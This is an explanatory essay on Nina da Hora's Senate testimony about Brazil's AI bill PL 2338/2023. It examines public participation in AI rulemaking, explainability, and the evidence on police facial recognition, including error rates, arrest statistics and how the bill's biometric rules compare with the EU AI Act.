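# Nina da Hora on Brazil's AI bill and inclusive AI governance

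## Who Nina da Hora is and how Brazil's AI bill came about

Nina da Hora is a Brazilian computer scientist who works on facial recognition and algorithmic racism, in which automated systems reproduce racial inequality. In 2022 and 2023 she gave evidence to the Brazilian Senate while it prepared a general law on artificial intelligence. The Senate passed the bill, PL 2338/2023 (PL stands for *projeto de lei*, or "bill"), in December 2024. Two years later, the Chamber of Deputies, the lower house of Congress, has still not voted on it.

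Nina da Hora, whose full name is Ana Carolina Silva das Neves da Hora, took her first degree in computer science at PUC-Rio, the Pontifical Catholic University of Rio de Janeiro. Much of her early work was teaching. According to *Ana Carolina da Hora*, a profile by the Rio science museum Museu do Amanhã, she coordinated a project in 2016 that taught programming to women, and later started a YouTube channel on computing and a podcast on African and Black scientists. She also became a researcher at the Centre for Technology and Society of the Getulio Vargas Foundation (FGV), a private university and research institution, and served on the transparency commission of the Superior Electoral Court, where she assessed the security and openness of Brazil's voting process.

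Da Hora has studied facial recognition since her final undergraduate project, *Ética em IA* (2021), which investigated algorithmic racism in the technology. She then completed a master's thesis on facial recognition at the State University of Campinas (Unicamp) in May 2026, according to the university's *Alumni* page. According to the author's note in *Imagens que a máquina lê, mundos que ela apaga*, her essay on what machines erase when they read images, she is already working on a second master's, in science and technology policy.

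Da Hora's position has hardened. In an undated profile in the A+ Alliance's *Global Directory*, written during her first master's, she described her research as "exploring and mitigating biases in facial recognition technologies". In *Frankenstein in the Pipeline*, from June 2026, she argued that greater accuracy cannot repair the harm and that institutions should stop using the technology to decide who people are. She gave her Senate evidence three and four years before that paper, so we shouldn't assume that it reflects her later view.

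In 2023 she was executive director of the Instituto da Hora, an organisation she founded to promote digital rights alongside Black and Indigenous communities. The byline of the June 2026 paper lists her affiliations as the institute and Unicamp, without a job title.

She has also sat on TikTok's safety advisory council for Brazil, according to BrazilJS's *TikTok apresenta Conselho Consultivo de Segurança do Brasil*. Stanford CCSRE's *Nina Da Hora*, a biography from when she was 25, says she had recently joined and took part in discussions of content policies, safety strategies and product launches. The museum's profile, which covers events up to the 2022 elections, still lists her as a member, so she was very probably on the council when she first appeared before the Senate. It is unclear whether she is still a member. Her membership is relevant because senators argued for months over how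 far the AI bill should reach into social media. DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, also partly funded a scholarship for her master's, and in the A+ Alliance profile she called herself a volunteer adviser to the Brazilian Presidency, which wants the bill passed. None of these ties shows that anyone shaped her evidence.

### From a bill of principles to a bill with penalties

Brazil's first serious attempt at an AI law was PL 21/2020, a bill by the deputy Eduardo Bismarck that the Chamber of Deputies passed in September 2021. The bill was short, consisting mostly of principles, such as transparency, security and respect for human dignity, and guidelines for public bodies. It left detailed rules to the regulators of each sector and told the state to intervene only where necessary. Its supporters favored this restraint because they thought a young technology needed room to develop and a health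 or banking regulator would know its own field better than Congress did.

Critics rightly said that the bill gave an injured person very little recourse against a company that ignored its principles. The bill had no penalties of its own and created no enforcement authority. Its non-discrimination principle called only for "mitigating" the possibility of discriminatory use. Its default for compensation was fault-based liability, under which victims must generally prove negligence or intent. That is very hard for someone turned down for a job by an opaque system, because the company holds the evidence. The principles could still have guided judges, so the bill would not have been entirely without effect.

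When PL 21/2020 reached the Senate, two other AI bills were already there, PL 5.051/2019 and PL 872/2021. In February 2022 the Senate set up a Commission of Jurists to draft a single text to replace all three. Ricardo Villas Bôas Cueva, a judge of the Superior Court of Justice, chaired it, and the law professor Laura Schertel Mendes was its rapporteur, the member who writes the report. The Commission held public hearings in the spring of 2022 and delivered its report and draft that December. Rodrigo Pacheco, then president of the Senate, introduced the draft as PL 2338/2023 in May 2023.

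The Commission had changed the method as well as the wording. Its draft used risk-based regulation, in which the rules get stricter as the potential harm from a use of AI increases, from no special duties to a ban. The same technique can therefore fall under different rules. Almost no obligations would apply to software that sorts photographs on a phone, while many would apply to similar software that helps decide who gets a job.

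In August 2023 senators approved a temporary committee to examine the AI bills together, according to RedeGN's *Marco regulatório da inteligência artificial no Brasil*. The committee planned to vote in July 2024, but its chair, Carlos Viana, postponed the vote, according to Brasil de Fato, a left-leaning news outlet. The official log, Senado Federal's *Projeto de Lei n° 2338, de 2023* (2023), records that the committee received 47 amendments on 2 December 2024 alone. Three days later it approved a new version by its rapporteur, Eduardo Gomes, who had accepted 84 of the 198 amendments in whole or in part.

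The committee made some large changes to the Commission's draft, which had made suppliers and operators of high-risk systems liable for damage whether or not they were at fault. The committee left liability to Brazil's existing consumer and civil codes instead. It also added provisions on workers and copyright. In the last round, it removed social media platforms' recommendation algorithms from the list of high-risk uses. This was a concession to senators who feared control over online speech, and the platforms welcomed it.

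The full Senate passed the committee's version on 10 December 2024, with four senators on record against it. The vote also archived seven other AI bills, including PL 21/2020.

### What the Senate's version would do

The bill begins with the rights of anyone affected by an AI system, who would be entitled to know that they are dealing with one, to have their privacy respected and not to suffer unlawful discrimination. People subject to high-risk systems would have further rights.

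A company that uses software to filter job applications would be covered by the bill's high-risk rules, which apply to recruitment and to areas such as education, health care and the courts. Before and during use, the company and its supplier would have to test the system, keep records of how it works, take steps against discriminatory results and carry out an "algorithmic impact assessment" of its likely effects on people's rights. A rejected applicant could ask for an explanation of the decision, contest it and request a human review. If the company ignored these obligations, the applicant could complain to a public authority as well as go to court.

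The bill would ban AI systems in its "excessive" risk class, which ranks above the high-risk class. The banned class includes systems that public authorities would use to score citizens on their social behaviour and then deny them services. It also includes remote biometric identification, such as matching faces on street cameras to a police list, but with exceptions for the police and the courts. Most AI systems would fall into neither class and would face only the general rules.

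The bill differs most clearly from PL 21/2020 in its enforcement. The national data protection authority, ANPD, would coordinate a network of regulators, and bodies such as the central bank would remain in charge of their own sectors. Penalties would range from a warning to suspension of the AI system, with fines of up to 50 million reais per violation or, for companies, up to 2% of their group's revenue in Brazil.

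In the presentation *Proteção de direitos fundamentais e novas tecnologias de Inteligência Artificial*, Pita, an official in the Presidency's communications secretariat, praised the Senate for listening to many sectors and for a text more flexible than the earlier drafts, with lighter rules for small firms. André Fernandes, a member of Coalizão Direitos na Rede, a coalition of digital-rights groups, told Brasil de Fato before the Senate vote that the text had improved but still had gaps in critical areas.

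### Where the bill stands

The Senate sent the bill to the Chamber on 17 March 2025. Congresso em Foco's *Regulação da IA avança* (2025) reported that Hugo Motta, the Chamber's president, created a special committee for it that May, with Aguinaldo Ribeiro as rapporteur and Luísa Canziani as chair. As the Chamber's rapporteur for PL 21/2020, Canziani had written a lighter version of the bill now under review. Câmara dos Deputados' *Plano de Trabalho* (2025) scheduled hearings from June to September 2025, followed by a report, debate and a vote.

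The Chamber has not yet voted on the bill. In June 2026, Motta ruled out a vote for the time being. Ribeiro's report was still in preparation, according to Correio do Povo's *Motta descarta votar regulamentação da IA nesta semana* (2026). Lins (2026) reported in *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado* that Motta also wanted talks with the Senate first. Under the constitution, if the Chamber changes the bill, it goes back to the Senate, which can accept or reject the changes, so a vote without an agreement could achieve little.

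By mid-July, Congress had postponed the vote until after the October elections, according to Startupi's *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal* (2026). Ribeiro was still the rapporteur in late August, according to PB Agora's *Aguinaldo defende protagonismo do Brasil na nova economia digital* (2026), but he had apparently not published his own text by early December. On 19 November 2026, the bill was awaiting a vote in the Chamber and was one of the government's year-end priorities, according to Jornal de Brasília's *Governo Lula prioriza regulação da IA e cotas no streaming* (2026).

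On 3 December 2026 the Chamber passed a competition bill meant to stop large technology platforms from favouring their own products (Vilanova, 2026). The bill is separate from PL 2338/2023, though the article's headline, *Câmara aprova PL que permite regulação das big techs no Brasil*, is easy to misread.

For now, the Senate's version is the one to judge. FIEMG (2025), the industry federation of the Brazilian state of Minas Gerais, also based its guide for companies on that version, dated 10 December 2024, and warned that it could still change.

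### When da Hora spoke

Da Hora's known appearances all fall before the Senate committee rewrote the bill:

- **12 May 2022, Commission of Jurists.** She spoke on a panel about the design of reliable AI, which covered security, accuracy, transparency, traceability and monitoring. The others on it included Fernanda Viégas of Google and Diogo Cortiz of the Pontifical Catholic University of São Paulo. Senado Federal's *Resultado da 4ª Reunião Ordinária Semipresencial da CJSUBIA* (2022), the official record, has her as a computer scientist, anti-racist hacker and cybersecurity researcher.
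- **17 April 2023, seminar in Brasília (attendance unconfirmed).** The Conselho da Justiça Federal (2023), the body that oversees the federal courts, hosted a seminar on AI regulation between the Commission's report and the introduction of the bill. Its programme had her on a panel on algorithmic discrimination, for the FGV centre. But the programme was a preliminary one, and it does not prove that she took part.
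- **19 October 2023, Senate hearing.** By now PL 2338/2023 was before the Senate, and she spoke for the Instituto da Hora. LGPD Brasil's *Audiência pública destaca regulação da IA*, an undated report of what appears to be this hearing, introduces her as the institute's executive director.

In her first appearance, da Hora spoke on the Commission's engineering panel, and so as a technical expert, although she is best known for her work on bias and discrimination. The Commission had held a panel on that subject earlier the same day, with the jurist Sílvio Almeida and the researcher Tarcízio Silva among the speakers. Her testimony does not by itself show that she opposed PL 21/2020, the older bill the Commission was meant to replace, since the Commission also heard from people with quite different interests, including Google's.

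## Who should take part in writing the rules

According to Senado Federal's *Notas Taquigráficas* (2022), the official transcript, Nina da Hora told the Commission of Jurists on 12 May 2022 that people help to shape AI by using it, so they should be the first to understand the debate about it and take part. Her example was the voice assistant. Companies first offered it for small chores, such as reading out the day's appointments or reminding someone to drink water. Disabled people then began using it as an aid, which she was certain nobody had expected, and the companies changed their plans to fit.

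Da Hora thought Brazil's debate kept returning to the fields and people already engaged in it, and that nobody was explaining it properly to everyone else. A small group already controlled the creation of AI, and she feared that a small group would also decide how to regulate it. She therefore thought the Senate needed to consider how to include society before it considered rules. She credited the hearings with bringing in researchers, civil society groups and companies, and said she did not mean to belittle the jurists.

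Her second reason comes from her own field, cybersecurity. Security researchers expect every innovation to bring vulnerabilities, but with AI they don't know which ones, because many arise only when people start using it. By then the system is already affecting them. If that is right, users' experience gives lawmakers evidence they can't get from a laboratory.

The voice assistant example supports da Hora's conclusion less well than it seems to. It shows that customers can change a product, which they did here without any hearing, but some of the people AI affects most never use it. Bianca Kremer, of the digital-rights group Coding Rights, described such a case to the Commission that afternoon. In 2015 Microsoft and the Argentine province of Salta began testing Project Horus, a system for predicting which girls would become pregnant as teenagers. It used data about more than 12,000 girls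 and young women, including their ethnicity, their disabilities and whether they had hot water at home. Researchers at the University of Buenos Aires found gross statistical errors in it. Brazil later tried it too, starting in Campina Grande, with data from social programmes. The girls whose data it used could not change the system as customers, but they have a claim to be heard because of what it could do to them. That is a better reason for da Hora's conclusion than the one she gave.

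In her evidence of 19 October 2023, recorded in Senado Federal's *Notas Taquigráficas* (2023), da Hora called for anthropology, history and the social sciences to join mathematics and computing, which she said often deal in certainties and look only at numbers. She wanted qualitative studies of how bias affects Brazilians, partly so that the Senate would have them when it wrote the law. This is sensible, since an error rate doesn't show how a wrong result affected someone. But it adds more experts, while her 2022 argument was about people who are not experts, and an anthropologist who studies welfare claimants doesn't speak for them.

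The public could contribute to the 2023 hearing through the Senate's website. The rapporteur, Eduardo Gomes, read out 13 questions and comments that people had sent, on subjects such as court rulings, fake videos and lost jobs. He invited the speakers to respond, but each had about ten minutes and their own talk to give, and few did. Gomes also asked the Senate's television channel to consider a programme condensing the hearings into something more people could follow, which is the kind of translation da Hora had found missing.

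### Documentation and public explanation

Da Hora distinguishes between documenting an AI system and explaining it to the public. The distinction concerns "explainability", or how well a given audience can understand a system's workings and decisions. She supports model cards, short documents that describe what an AI model is for, how its developers tested it and where it fails. She also wants companies to be open about the rules behind automated decisions. But she told the Commission that people outside the field would not understand a model card, so publishing one is not enough to explain a system to the public.

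Da Hora gives the example of a user who reads in an advertisement that logging in with her face is safer than typing a password in the street. She tries it, and the app doesn't recognise her. A model card might report that the system does worse in poor light or on certain groups of people, but the user is unlikely to look for it, and if she finds it she may not see how it applies to her. She needs to know whether the failure is her fault, what she can do about it and how else she can log in. Da Hora said the explanation had to be very well designed for the public, but did not specify what it should contain.

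Documentation can still protect people who never read it. Alexandre Pacheco da Silva, a law professor at the Getulio Vargas Foundation who spoke on the same panel, proposed that developers keep mandatory records of their data, their tests and their efforts against bias. An authority could later use these records to judge whether a disputed decision was legal. To protect trade secrets, developers could describe the system itself in general terms, but they would give much more detail on their safeguards.

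Gustavo Zaniboni, representing govDADOS, an association concerned with the governance of personal data, raised a more basic difficulty at the 2023 hearing. The bill called for an explanation of the logic and criteria behind a system's results. Zaniboni said developers could describe the system as a whole and open it to auditors, but could not explain why its model produced one output rather than another. He showed the senators a simple neural network that reads handwritten digits with 97.7% accuracy. It had misread a fairly clear six, and he said that, as a developer, he could not explain why. He argued that looking inside the model would not help, especially if it had billions of parameters. If he could explain how an input led to an output, he said, he would write an ordinary program, which is cheaper and more predictable.

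Explaining one result afterwards is a much smaller task than writing rules in advance that produce every result. Fernanda Viégas, the Google researcher on da Hora's 2022 panel, told the Commission that machine learning was not a complete black box. She said developers could sometimes tell what in the data had led to a particular decision, but they still could not give a general explanation of everything a system did.

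The company can also give the locked-out user much of what she needs without knowing what happened inside the network. It can tell her about known causes of failure, offer her a password instead and give her someone to complain to. Zaniboni's objection matters if she asks why the system rejected her face in particular. The true answer may be that nobody knows, and a law that demanded more would lead companies to make up an explanation.

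Viégas's own proposal was to fit the explanation to the audience. Engineers can work with mathematical concepts, professionals need the concepts of their own trade, and lay users need plain ones. She gave two examples from Google:

- **Air fares.** Google's flight search could predict prices accurately, but users ignored it. A bare message that today was a good day to buy sounded like a sales pitch. The team then tried giving the full forecast, with a 75% chance of a $17 rise within five days, and people found it confusing and stressful. What worked was a simple chart showing whether the fare was low, typical or high, with its recent history.
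- **Cancer diagnosis.** Pathologists did not trust a model that gave them a percentage chance of cancer. They began using the system after her team let them search for similar patients by features they already looked for, such as fused glands.

These cases support da Hora's claim that disclosure alone doesn't produce understanding, but they are weaker evidence that a tailored explanation protects anyone. Google wanted people to trust and use its predictions, and it measured success by whether they did. The user who can't log in, or a job applicant rejected by software, may need reasons to distrust the system.

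Da Hora agreed on the panel that law, journalism and computing need different explanations, and then asked, "And society?" The question was a little unfair to Viégas, who had included lay users, though these were customers deciding whether to buy a ticket. Da Hora was thinking of citizens who would have to follow an argument about regulation. In the closing debate, Viégas moved closer to da Hora's view, asking which participatory methods could bring in people without technical training and suggesting that the rules encourage such methods.

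### Who teaches the public and who is responsible

The panel's moderator, Juliano Maranhão, asked how ordinary citizens could join a debate that presupposes some knowledge of the technology, and whether developers should have a duty to teach them or a public or private body should do it. Da Hora didn't choose between the two. She wanted the effort to fit Brazil's education system, where courses and workshops were already making technology accessible to people who had not enrolled in technical degrees. She said these courses lacked critical reflection and proposed connecting them with philosophy, sociology and perhaps history and geography. She also thought the companies that provide them should feel some pressure to include that reflection.

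Da Hora directed part of her argument at her own profession. Software engineers learn to sort requirements and drop those outside a project's scope, often without asking how society will use the result. Her argument therefore covers the education of programmers better than that of the public. It leaves open who would pay for the teaching and who would reach adults not enrolled in a course.

Da Hora was clearer about responsibility, which she said belongs to relations between human beings. She argued that talk of "the algorithm's responsibility" impoverishes the idea. A person can recognise an error and decide whether to correct it, whereas people have to tell a machine that it has made one. If everyone blames the machine, nobody can be held legally accountable. She also didn't want to shift all the blame onto programmers, who work to instructions and often hand over unfinished code to someone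 else. She placed more of the responsibility with the managers of the team and the business.

That is a good corrective, but it is hard to apply when several businesses are involved. Zaniboni pointed out that one company may train a general model, another refine it and a third build it into an application, while the bill he was discussing recognised only suppliers and operators. He proposed regulating the development process strictly, as aviation does. A developer who had followed the process openly would not be to blame for a crash, and investigators would use what they learned to improve the process. Engineers may report faults more readily under such a rule, but it might also leave nobody responsible for a person's injury, which is roughly what da Hora was warning against.

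Da Hora told the Commission that rules could mitigate algorithmic racism but not end it, because racial and gender bias are social problems that AI reproduces on a large scale. Zaniboni, who disagreed with much of the bill's approach, made the same point using the example of a nursing course whose students have mostly been women. A system that learns from past admissions will probably repeat the pattern even if every record is correct. He thought an ethics committee should then ask whether to automate the selection at all. Da Hora also suggested that all the problems now arising from AI tools were social. That is too broad, because when an AI tool misreads the digit six, the error has no obvious social cause.

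She applied the same caution to hiring. A team of "50% Black people and 50% women" would still have biases, she said, perhaps about disability or social class. Her point means that a company can't cite the make-up of its staff as proof that its system is fair. She wasn't arguing against diverse teams, since she had opened by asking for people with different life contexts. She doubted that this debate belonged in regulation and wanted to pursue it with the companies.

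This was also the only time in her two Senate statements that da Hora named Black people as a group. She spoke of racial bias and algorithmic racism, but mostly of "society", and she didn't mention Indigenous people or the residents of Brazil's urban peripheries. She did not ask for seats for any of these groups, though other people did.

### The Commission's membership and its critics

The Commission's 18 members were all jurists, and none was an Afro-descendant Brazilian, according to *Inteligência Artificial e Discriminação Racial no Brasil* (2024), a report by the internet research institute IRIS. At the start, the digital-rights coalition Coalizão Direitos na Rede had welcomed the Commission but criticised the absence of Black and Indigenous jurists and the lack of regional balance in its open letter of 23 February 2022, *Artificial Intelligence Regulation*. The coalition asked the Senate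 to appoint more members. It also asked the Commission to hold hearings with racial and gender parity and to set up groups with specialists from outside law.

Ação Educativa's *A Importância da Participação Social na Regulação da Inteligência Artificial no Brasil* (2024), a joint statement by civil society groups, says that the hearings partly solved this problem by including a wider and more diverse list of speakers. The signatories, who included the Black movement organisation MNU, a front of Black jurists and a centre for the defence of Black people in the state of Pará, still complained that the Commission had not adopted recommendations such as a ban on facial recognition. Witnesses can argue for a measure, but the Commission's members decide what goes into the draft. It doesn't follow that Black members would have voted for a ban.

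The Commission also took written evidence. Senado Federal's *Nota Informativa* (2022), a digest by the Senate's advisers, sorted 102 documents by type of contributor. Most business submissions praised a law built on principles, while several civil society groups considered principles insufficient without means of enforcement. The Commission's draft was closer to the second position, with binding duties and penalties. Business therefore didn't get everything it wanted, though the digest can't show which submissions changed the jurists' minds. In April 2023 Coalizão Direitos na Rede (2023) urged the Senate to introduce the Commission's text and open it to wider participation. The coalition evidently thought the draft was worth having, even though it objected to who wrote it.

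Complaints continued when the senators took over. The 2024 statement repeats a criticism that the senators' committee announced a hearing only in the week it took place and did not explain how it chose the speakers. ITS Rio (2024), a technology policy institute, found participation but little diversity in the bill's passage through Congress. It cited the public consultations on Brazil's internet and data protection laws as better models.

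### Participation in the Senate's text

In the provisions most relevant to da Hora's example, the text that the Senate passed deals more with informing people than with consulting them. Under Article 5, the information people receive about their interactions with an AI system must be free, accessible and easy to understand, and must include standard icons. Systems used solely for cybersecurity and cyberdefence are exempt. Data Privacy Brasil's *Contribuições à Comissão Especial de Inteligência Artificial da Câmara dos Deputados* (2025) quotes both this article and a duty to use simple, clear language in systems intended for vulnerable groups.

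The AI bill that Brazil's Federal Senate published in 2023 included a right to human participation in decisions. That right concerns a person's involvement in an automated decision and gives the public no role in setting the rules.

Affected people could have more influence through the algorithmic impact assessment. Article 26, as quoted in a presentation on the Câmara dos Deputados website, requires the first assessment before a high-risk system reaches the market. Jamila Venturini, of the Latin American group Derechos Digitales, told the Commission in 2022 that public bodies should consult potentially affected groups in such assessments, and not only online. People would have a real chance of stopping a system if they were consulted before a city bought it, but afterwards they could usually only ask for changes.

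Data Privacy Brasil wants the law to set the procedure for these assessments and to remove the sectoral regulators' power to define it. This would make it harder for a weak regulator to reduce the assessments to paperwork. But a hospital and a bank may need to consult different people in different ways, and Congress can't easily foresee these differences.

The 2024 civil society statement also called for civil society to have a place in the enforcement system and on its council of regulators. It recommended that a proposed committee of AI experts include members from the humanities, social sciences and arts, much as da Hora had urged the previous October. These requests concerned an earlier draft of the bill.

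The plain-language duty in the Senate's text applies to systems *intended for* vulnerable groups, but the bill does not define "vulnerable group". Data Privacy Brasil proposes a definition that covers people at greater risk from AI because of factors including race or ethnicity. A face login like the one that locked out da Hora's user is intended for everyone, so even under that definition its maker could argue that the duty did not apply, however often the system failed Black users.

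## Facial recognition and the limits on biometric surveillance

People use face matching both to unlock phones and to find fugitives, but these are different tasks. In *Revelando rostos, ocultando sujeitos*, Fernandes, Branco and colleagues call the first verification, in which the phone checks whether a face matches its owner's stored face. The second is identification, which compares a face with every face on a list. Police use cameras to do this to passers-by, usually without their knowledge.

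In her 2021 undergraduate thesis, da Hora described how police facial recognition works. Software finds a face in the camera image, separates it from the background, and corrects for angle and lighting. A neural network converts the result into a template, a list of numbers representing the face's features. The system compares this template with those of the people on the police list and gives each pair a similarity score. If a score passes a set threshold, officers receive an alert and decide whether to stop the person.

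A high similarity score doesn't prove that two images show the same person. Matching faces is also harder on the street than when unlocking a phone. A phone's owner holds still, less than a metre from the lens, while a surveillance camera may film someone who is far away, in bad light and looking elsewhere.

Someone also has to choose the match threshold. With a lower threshold, the police will find more of the people they want but will also stop more people they aren't looking for.

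### Why a low error rate can still mean many false alerts

Suppose that 100,000 people attend a street festival and 20 of them are on the police list. (All the numbers here are invented.) The system wrongly flags one in every 1,000 people who are not on the list and correctly flags 90% of those who are. The police would receive about 100 false alerts and 18 correct ones. About 85% of the alerts would point to the wrong person, even though the system was right about 99.9% of the people who weren't on the list.

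The police could raise the threshold. If the system then wrongly flagged only one in 10,000 people and spotted 70% of those on the list, there would be about 10 false alerts and 14 correct ones. Far fewer people in the crowd would be wrongly flagged, but the system would miss six fugitives instead of two.

The result depends heavily on how rare wanted people are. With 1,000 of them at the festival, the first setting would produce 900 correct alerts and only 99 false ones. We therefore learn little from a single accuracy figure. Daniel Edler Duarte, a researcher at the State University of Rio de Janeiro, makes a similar point in *Surveillance Algorithms*, an unsigned article on Brazilian policing written after October 2025. He says that a system with 95% accuracy would still make thousands of errors. This is true if 5% of passers-by trigger a false alert. But a supplier might use "95% accuracy"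 to mean that the system finds 95% of wanted people, which leaves the number of false alerts unknown.

An officer can compare the two photographs and dismiss a false alert before it leads to a false arrest. How often officers do this depends on their training and how much time they have to look.

### What the arrest figures show

According to *Surveillance Algorithms*, more than 90% of arrests based on facial recognition in Brazil involve Black people. The article attributes the figure to the Public Security Observatory Network, a group of research centres, but gives no year or sample. It probably comes from the same 2019 survey as the 90.5% da Hora cites in her thesis. The researchers counted 151 arrests between March and October of that year but knew the race of only 42 of the people arrested, 38 of whom were Black.

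The figure comes from a small sample taken in the technology's first months on Brazilian streets. Facial recognition now operates in 21 of the country's 27 states (counting the Federal District), so the figure doesn't reliably describe arrests today.

The 90% figure is the share of arrests in the survey that were of Black people, not an error rate. A system that never made a mistake would produce the same share if 90% of the wanted people who passed the cameras were Black. Just over half of the arrests were in Bahia, where about four in five people are Black or mixed-race. The share also depends on who is on the police list. Thallita Lima, who coordinates research at O Panóptico, a project that monitors police technology, says in the article that the list consists of people with outstanding warrants, and that Brazil's prison population is predominantly Black.

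The share does measure who is arrested through the technology, rightly or wrongly. If police and courts have treated Black people unfairly, the list will reflect that, and cameras will help enforce it. This is close to da Hora's point when she called algorithmic racism structural rather than technical, a view she credited to studies in the social sciences, law, design and communication. The arrest figures are consistent with her argument, but they can't show how much of the disparity is unjust.

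To measure error, researchers would need to know how many people in each group were scanned by the cameras but weren't on the list, and how many of those people the system flagged. Lima says Bahia's police are too secretive for anyone to know whether their system works.

In December 2025 the British government published the National Physical Laboratory's tests of the facial recognition software that police use to search their national database. At a low threshold, searches for people who weren't in the database returned a false match for 0.04% of white people, 4% of Asian people and 5.5% of Black people. The rate was 9.9% for Black women and 0.4% for Black men. This supports da Hora's statement in *Surveillance Algorithms* that facial recognition makes more errors on Black faces. But British police run these searches on stored images after a crime, so the same rates may not hold for live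 cameras in Brazil, which may use different software and thresholds.

*Gender Shades*, a 2018 study by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, tested how well software guessed a person's gender, which is a different task from matching a face to a police list. Microsoft's software had an error rate of 12.9% for darker-skinned people and 0.7% for lighter-skinned people. Da Hora cited the study in her thesis but misreported the error rate on Black faces as 93.6%. That figure is the share of the software's mistakes that involved darker-skinned people.

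Even software that was equally accurate for everyone could produce more false alerts for some groups than for others. A stranger is more likely to resemble someone of the same race and sex, so a mostly Black watchlist gives Black passers-by more chances of a false match, and better training data wouldn't remove that problem.

### The detention of Gildeane Taislane Santos

In November 2023, military police surrounded Santos, a young Afro-Brazilian woman, at Pré-Caju, a music festival in the north-eastern city of Aracaju. According to *Surveillance Algorithms*, the facial recognition system had mistaken her for a wanted person. She said officers took her phone, smashed her glass on the floor and put her in a police car. She had left her identity document at home. When her parents brought it to the station, a quick check confirmed the mistake.

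The article describes the location carelessly, at one point placing Santos in Copacabana, in Rio de Janeiro. One case can't show how common false alerts are, but it does show the harm they can cause. Officers detained her before establishing who she was.

Human checks can fail as well. Da Hora cited a survey by Condege, a council of public defenders, which found that 83% of people wrongly jailed through photographic recognition were Black. Those cases involved people identifying suspects from photographs, so they aren't evidence about face-matching software, but they do suggest that having someone glance at two pictures is a weak safeguard.

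### Whether da Hora wants a ban

In 2022, Da Hora warned the Commission of Jurists about AI's undiscovered weaknesses and said that facial biometrics was her main subject. According to Senado Federal's transcript, she also said that Brazil's public security data were biased from the moment of collection and that nobody should trust them completely. She thought Brazil could not regulate tools such as facial recognition without understanding its own circumstances. Her remarks could support either a pause or strict rules, but she did not ask the Senate for a ban or a moratorium, or say which approach she preferred.

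Other witnesses were more specific. Jamila Venturini of Derechos Digitales told the same meeting that Michelle Bachelet, then the UN's human rights chief, had called for a moratorium on facial recognition. At the October 2023 hearing, André Lucas Fernandes, who coordinated *Revelando rostos, ocultando sujeitos*, warned senators about facial recognition and false positives in a country where most poor people are Black. Da Hora spoke in general terms about racial and gender bias that day and, according to the Senado Federal's transcript, didn't mention facial recognition.

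In her thesis, da Hora reported that San Francisco had banned its police and other agencies from using facial recognition and that Germany's governing coalition supported a ban in public places, but she did not ask Brazil to do the same. She wanted computer scientists to study ethics and racism, and people who aren't white to lead the redesign of the technology. She also complained that the federal government had ended facial recognition trials in five municipalities without explaining the process or the results.

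In *Surveillance Algorithms*, da Hora blames the risks of facial recognition on "lack of regulation, historical racial inequality, and the opaque use" of the systems by police. Regulation could address at least some of these causes. But she also says that the technology has been used to monitor protests, football supporters and Carnival street parades, and that the monitoring discourages people from protesting. Greater accuracy would make this worse, because the police could identify more protesters.

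*Frankenstein in the Pipeline*, her June 2026 paper, is still the clearest statement of her view. It calls for institutions to stop using facial recognition to decide who people are. Taken literally, that rules out any police use of the technology to identify people, and phrases such as "strict limits" no longer describe her position.

Da Hora reportedly also belongs to Tire Meu Rosto da Sua Mira ("Get my face out of your sights"), a campaign by Coalizão Direitos na Rede, though this is unconfirmed. The campaign's open letter calls for a total ban on facial recognition in public security, according to Fernandes and colleagues. Another campaign, Sai da Minha Cara ("Get out of my face"), persuaded more than 50 state and local legislators from several parties to introduce bills proposing bans at the same time.

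Fernandes and colleagues make a legal argument that doesn't depend on the error rate. Scanning a crowd treats everyone in it as a possible suspect, which they think reverses the presumption of innocence. Anyone the system flags may then have to prove who they are, as Santos did. Supporters of the cameras can reply that police already check number plates and documents without presuming guilt, though drivers can see a checkpoint, and it is much easier to go out without a car than to hide one's face in public.

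### The case for police use

Police forces and city governments usually defend the cameras by citing the number of fugitives caught with them. This argument deserves more weight than many campaigners give it. A judge has already ordered the arrest of anyone with a valid warrant, and victims have an interest in seeing the order carried out. No officer can memorise thousands of faces. An alert gives the police a specific reason for a stop, which they can check against a court record. Stops based on an officer's suspicion often lack such a reason, and da Hora herself says that police stops fall mainly on young Black people and residents of the urban peripheries.

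A count of captures doesn't show how many people officers stopped by mistake or how many of the fugitives they would have found anyway. It also gives every warrant the same weight. Researchers from CESeC, a centre for the study of security and citizenship, and Lapin, an internet policy laboratory, asked states for data on arrests made with facial recognition. Bahia reported the most arrests among the few states that answered, but more than half of the arrests were for minor crimes, according to *Surveillance Algorithms*.

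Bahia's contract, which covers 78 of the state's 417 municipalities, was to cost about $126 million up to July 2026. The state government considers the project a success. Lima replies that crime has not improved and that killings by police have increased. This doesn't prove the cameras failed, since crime might have been worse without them. But a government that spends this much should be able to show a benefit, and it could start by publishing the number of false alerts and mistaken stops alongside the number of arrests.

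### What the police could do under the bill

Brazil has no national law on police use of facial recognition. Its data protection law treats biometric data as sensitive, but exempts public security and leaves that area to a separate law that Congress has not passed. States and cities therefore make their own rules, and the data protection authority has no direct power over police facial recognition projects.

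The table compares the bill as Pacheco introduced it in 2023, the Senate's text of December 2024 and the European Union's AI Act of 2024. There is no Chamber version yet.

| | Original bill (Article 15) | Senate's text (Article 13) | EU AI Act (Article 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **General rule** | Police may use continuous remote identification in public places only if a specific federal law provides for it and a court authorises it | Bans real-time remote identification in public places, with exceptions | Bans police use of real-time remote identification in public places, with exceptions that apply only where national law allows them |
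| **Suspects** | Crimes with a maximum sentence of more than two years | Criminal investigations, but not of petty offences; police need a prior court order, reasonable evidence against the person and no other way to get the proof | Listed serious crimes with a maximum sentence of at least four years |
| **Crimes in progress** | Yes | Crimes punishable by more than two years in prison; police must inform a judge immediately | No general exception |
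| **People with arrest warrants** | No separate exception | Yes, with no minimum seriousness | Only for the listed serious crimes |
| **Victims and missing people** | Yes | Yes, and also serious and imminent threats to life or safety | Missing people and victims of certain crimes; also imminent threats to life and terrorist threats |

The most important exception in the Senate's text is for arrest warrants. Brazilian police already use the cameras mainly to compare passers-by with a list of people with outstanding warrants, so the text would ban real-time identification in general but permit its main existing use. The exception would cover warrants for murder and for unpaid child support, a debt for which Brazilian courts can jail people.

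Under the original bill, the police could not have used continuous remote identification until Congress passed a separate federal law. This was in practice a moratorium, although the bill didn't use the word. The Senate's text drops this condition.

European police also have exceptions, but they need permission from a court or an independent authority for each use. In an urgent case, they may start first and request permission within 24 hours. They must also limit the search by time, place and person. A permanent network that checks a whole city against every open warrant would be very hard to justify under those rules. Under the Senate's text, it could probably continue, subject to a general requirement that its use be proportionate and strictly necessary.

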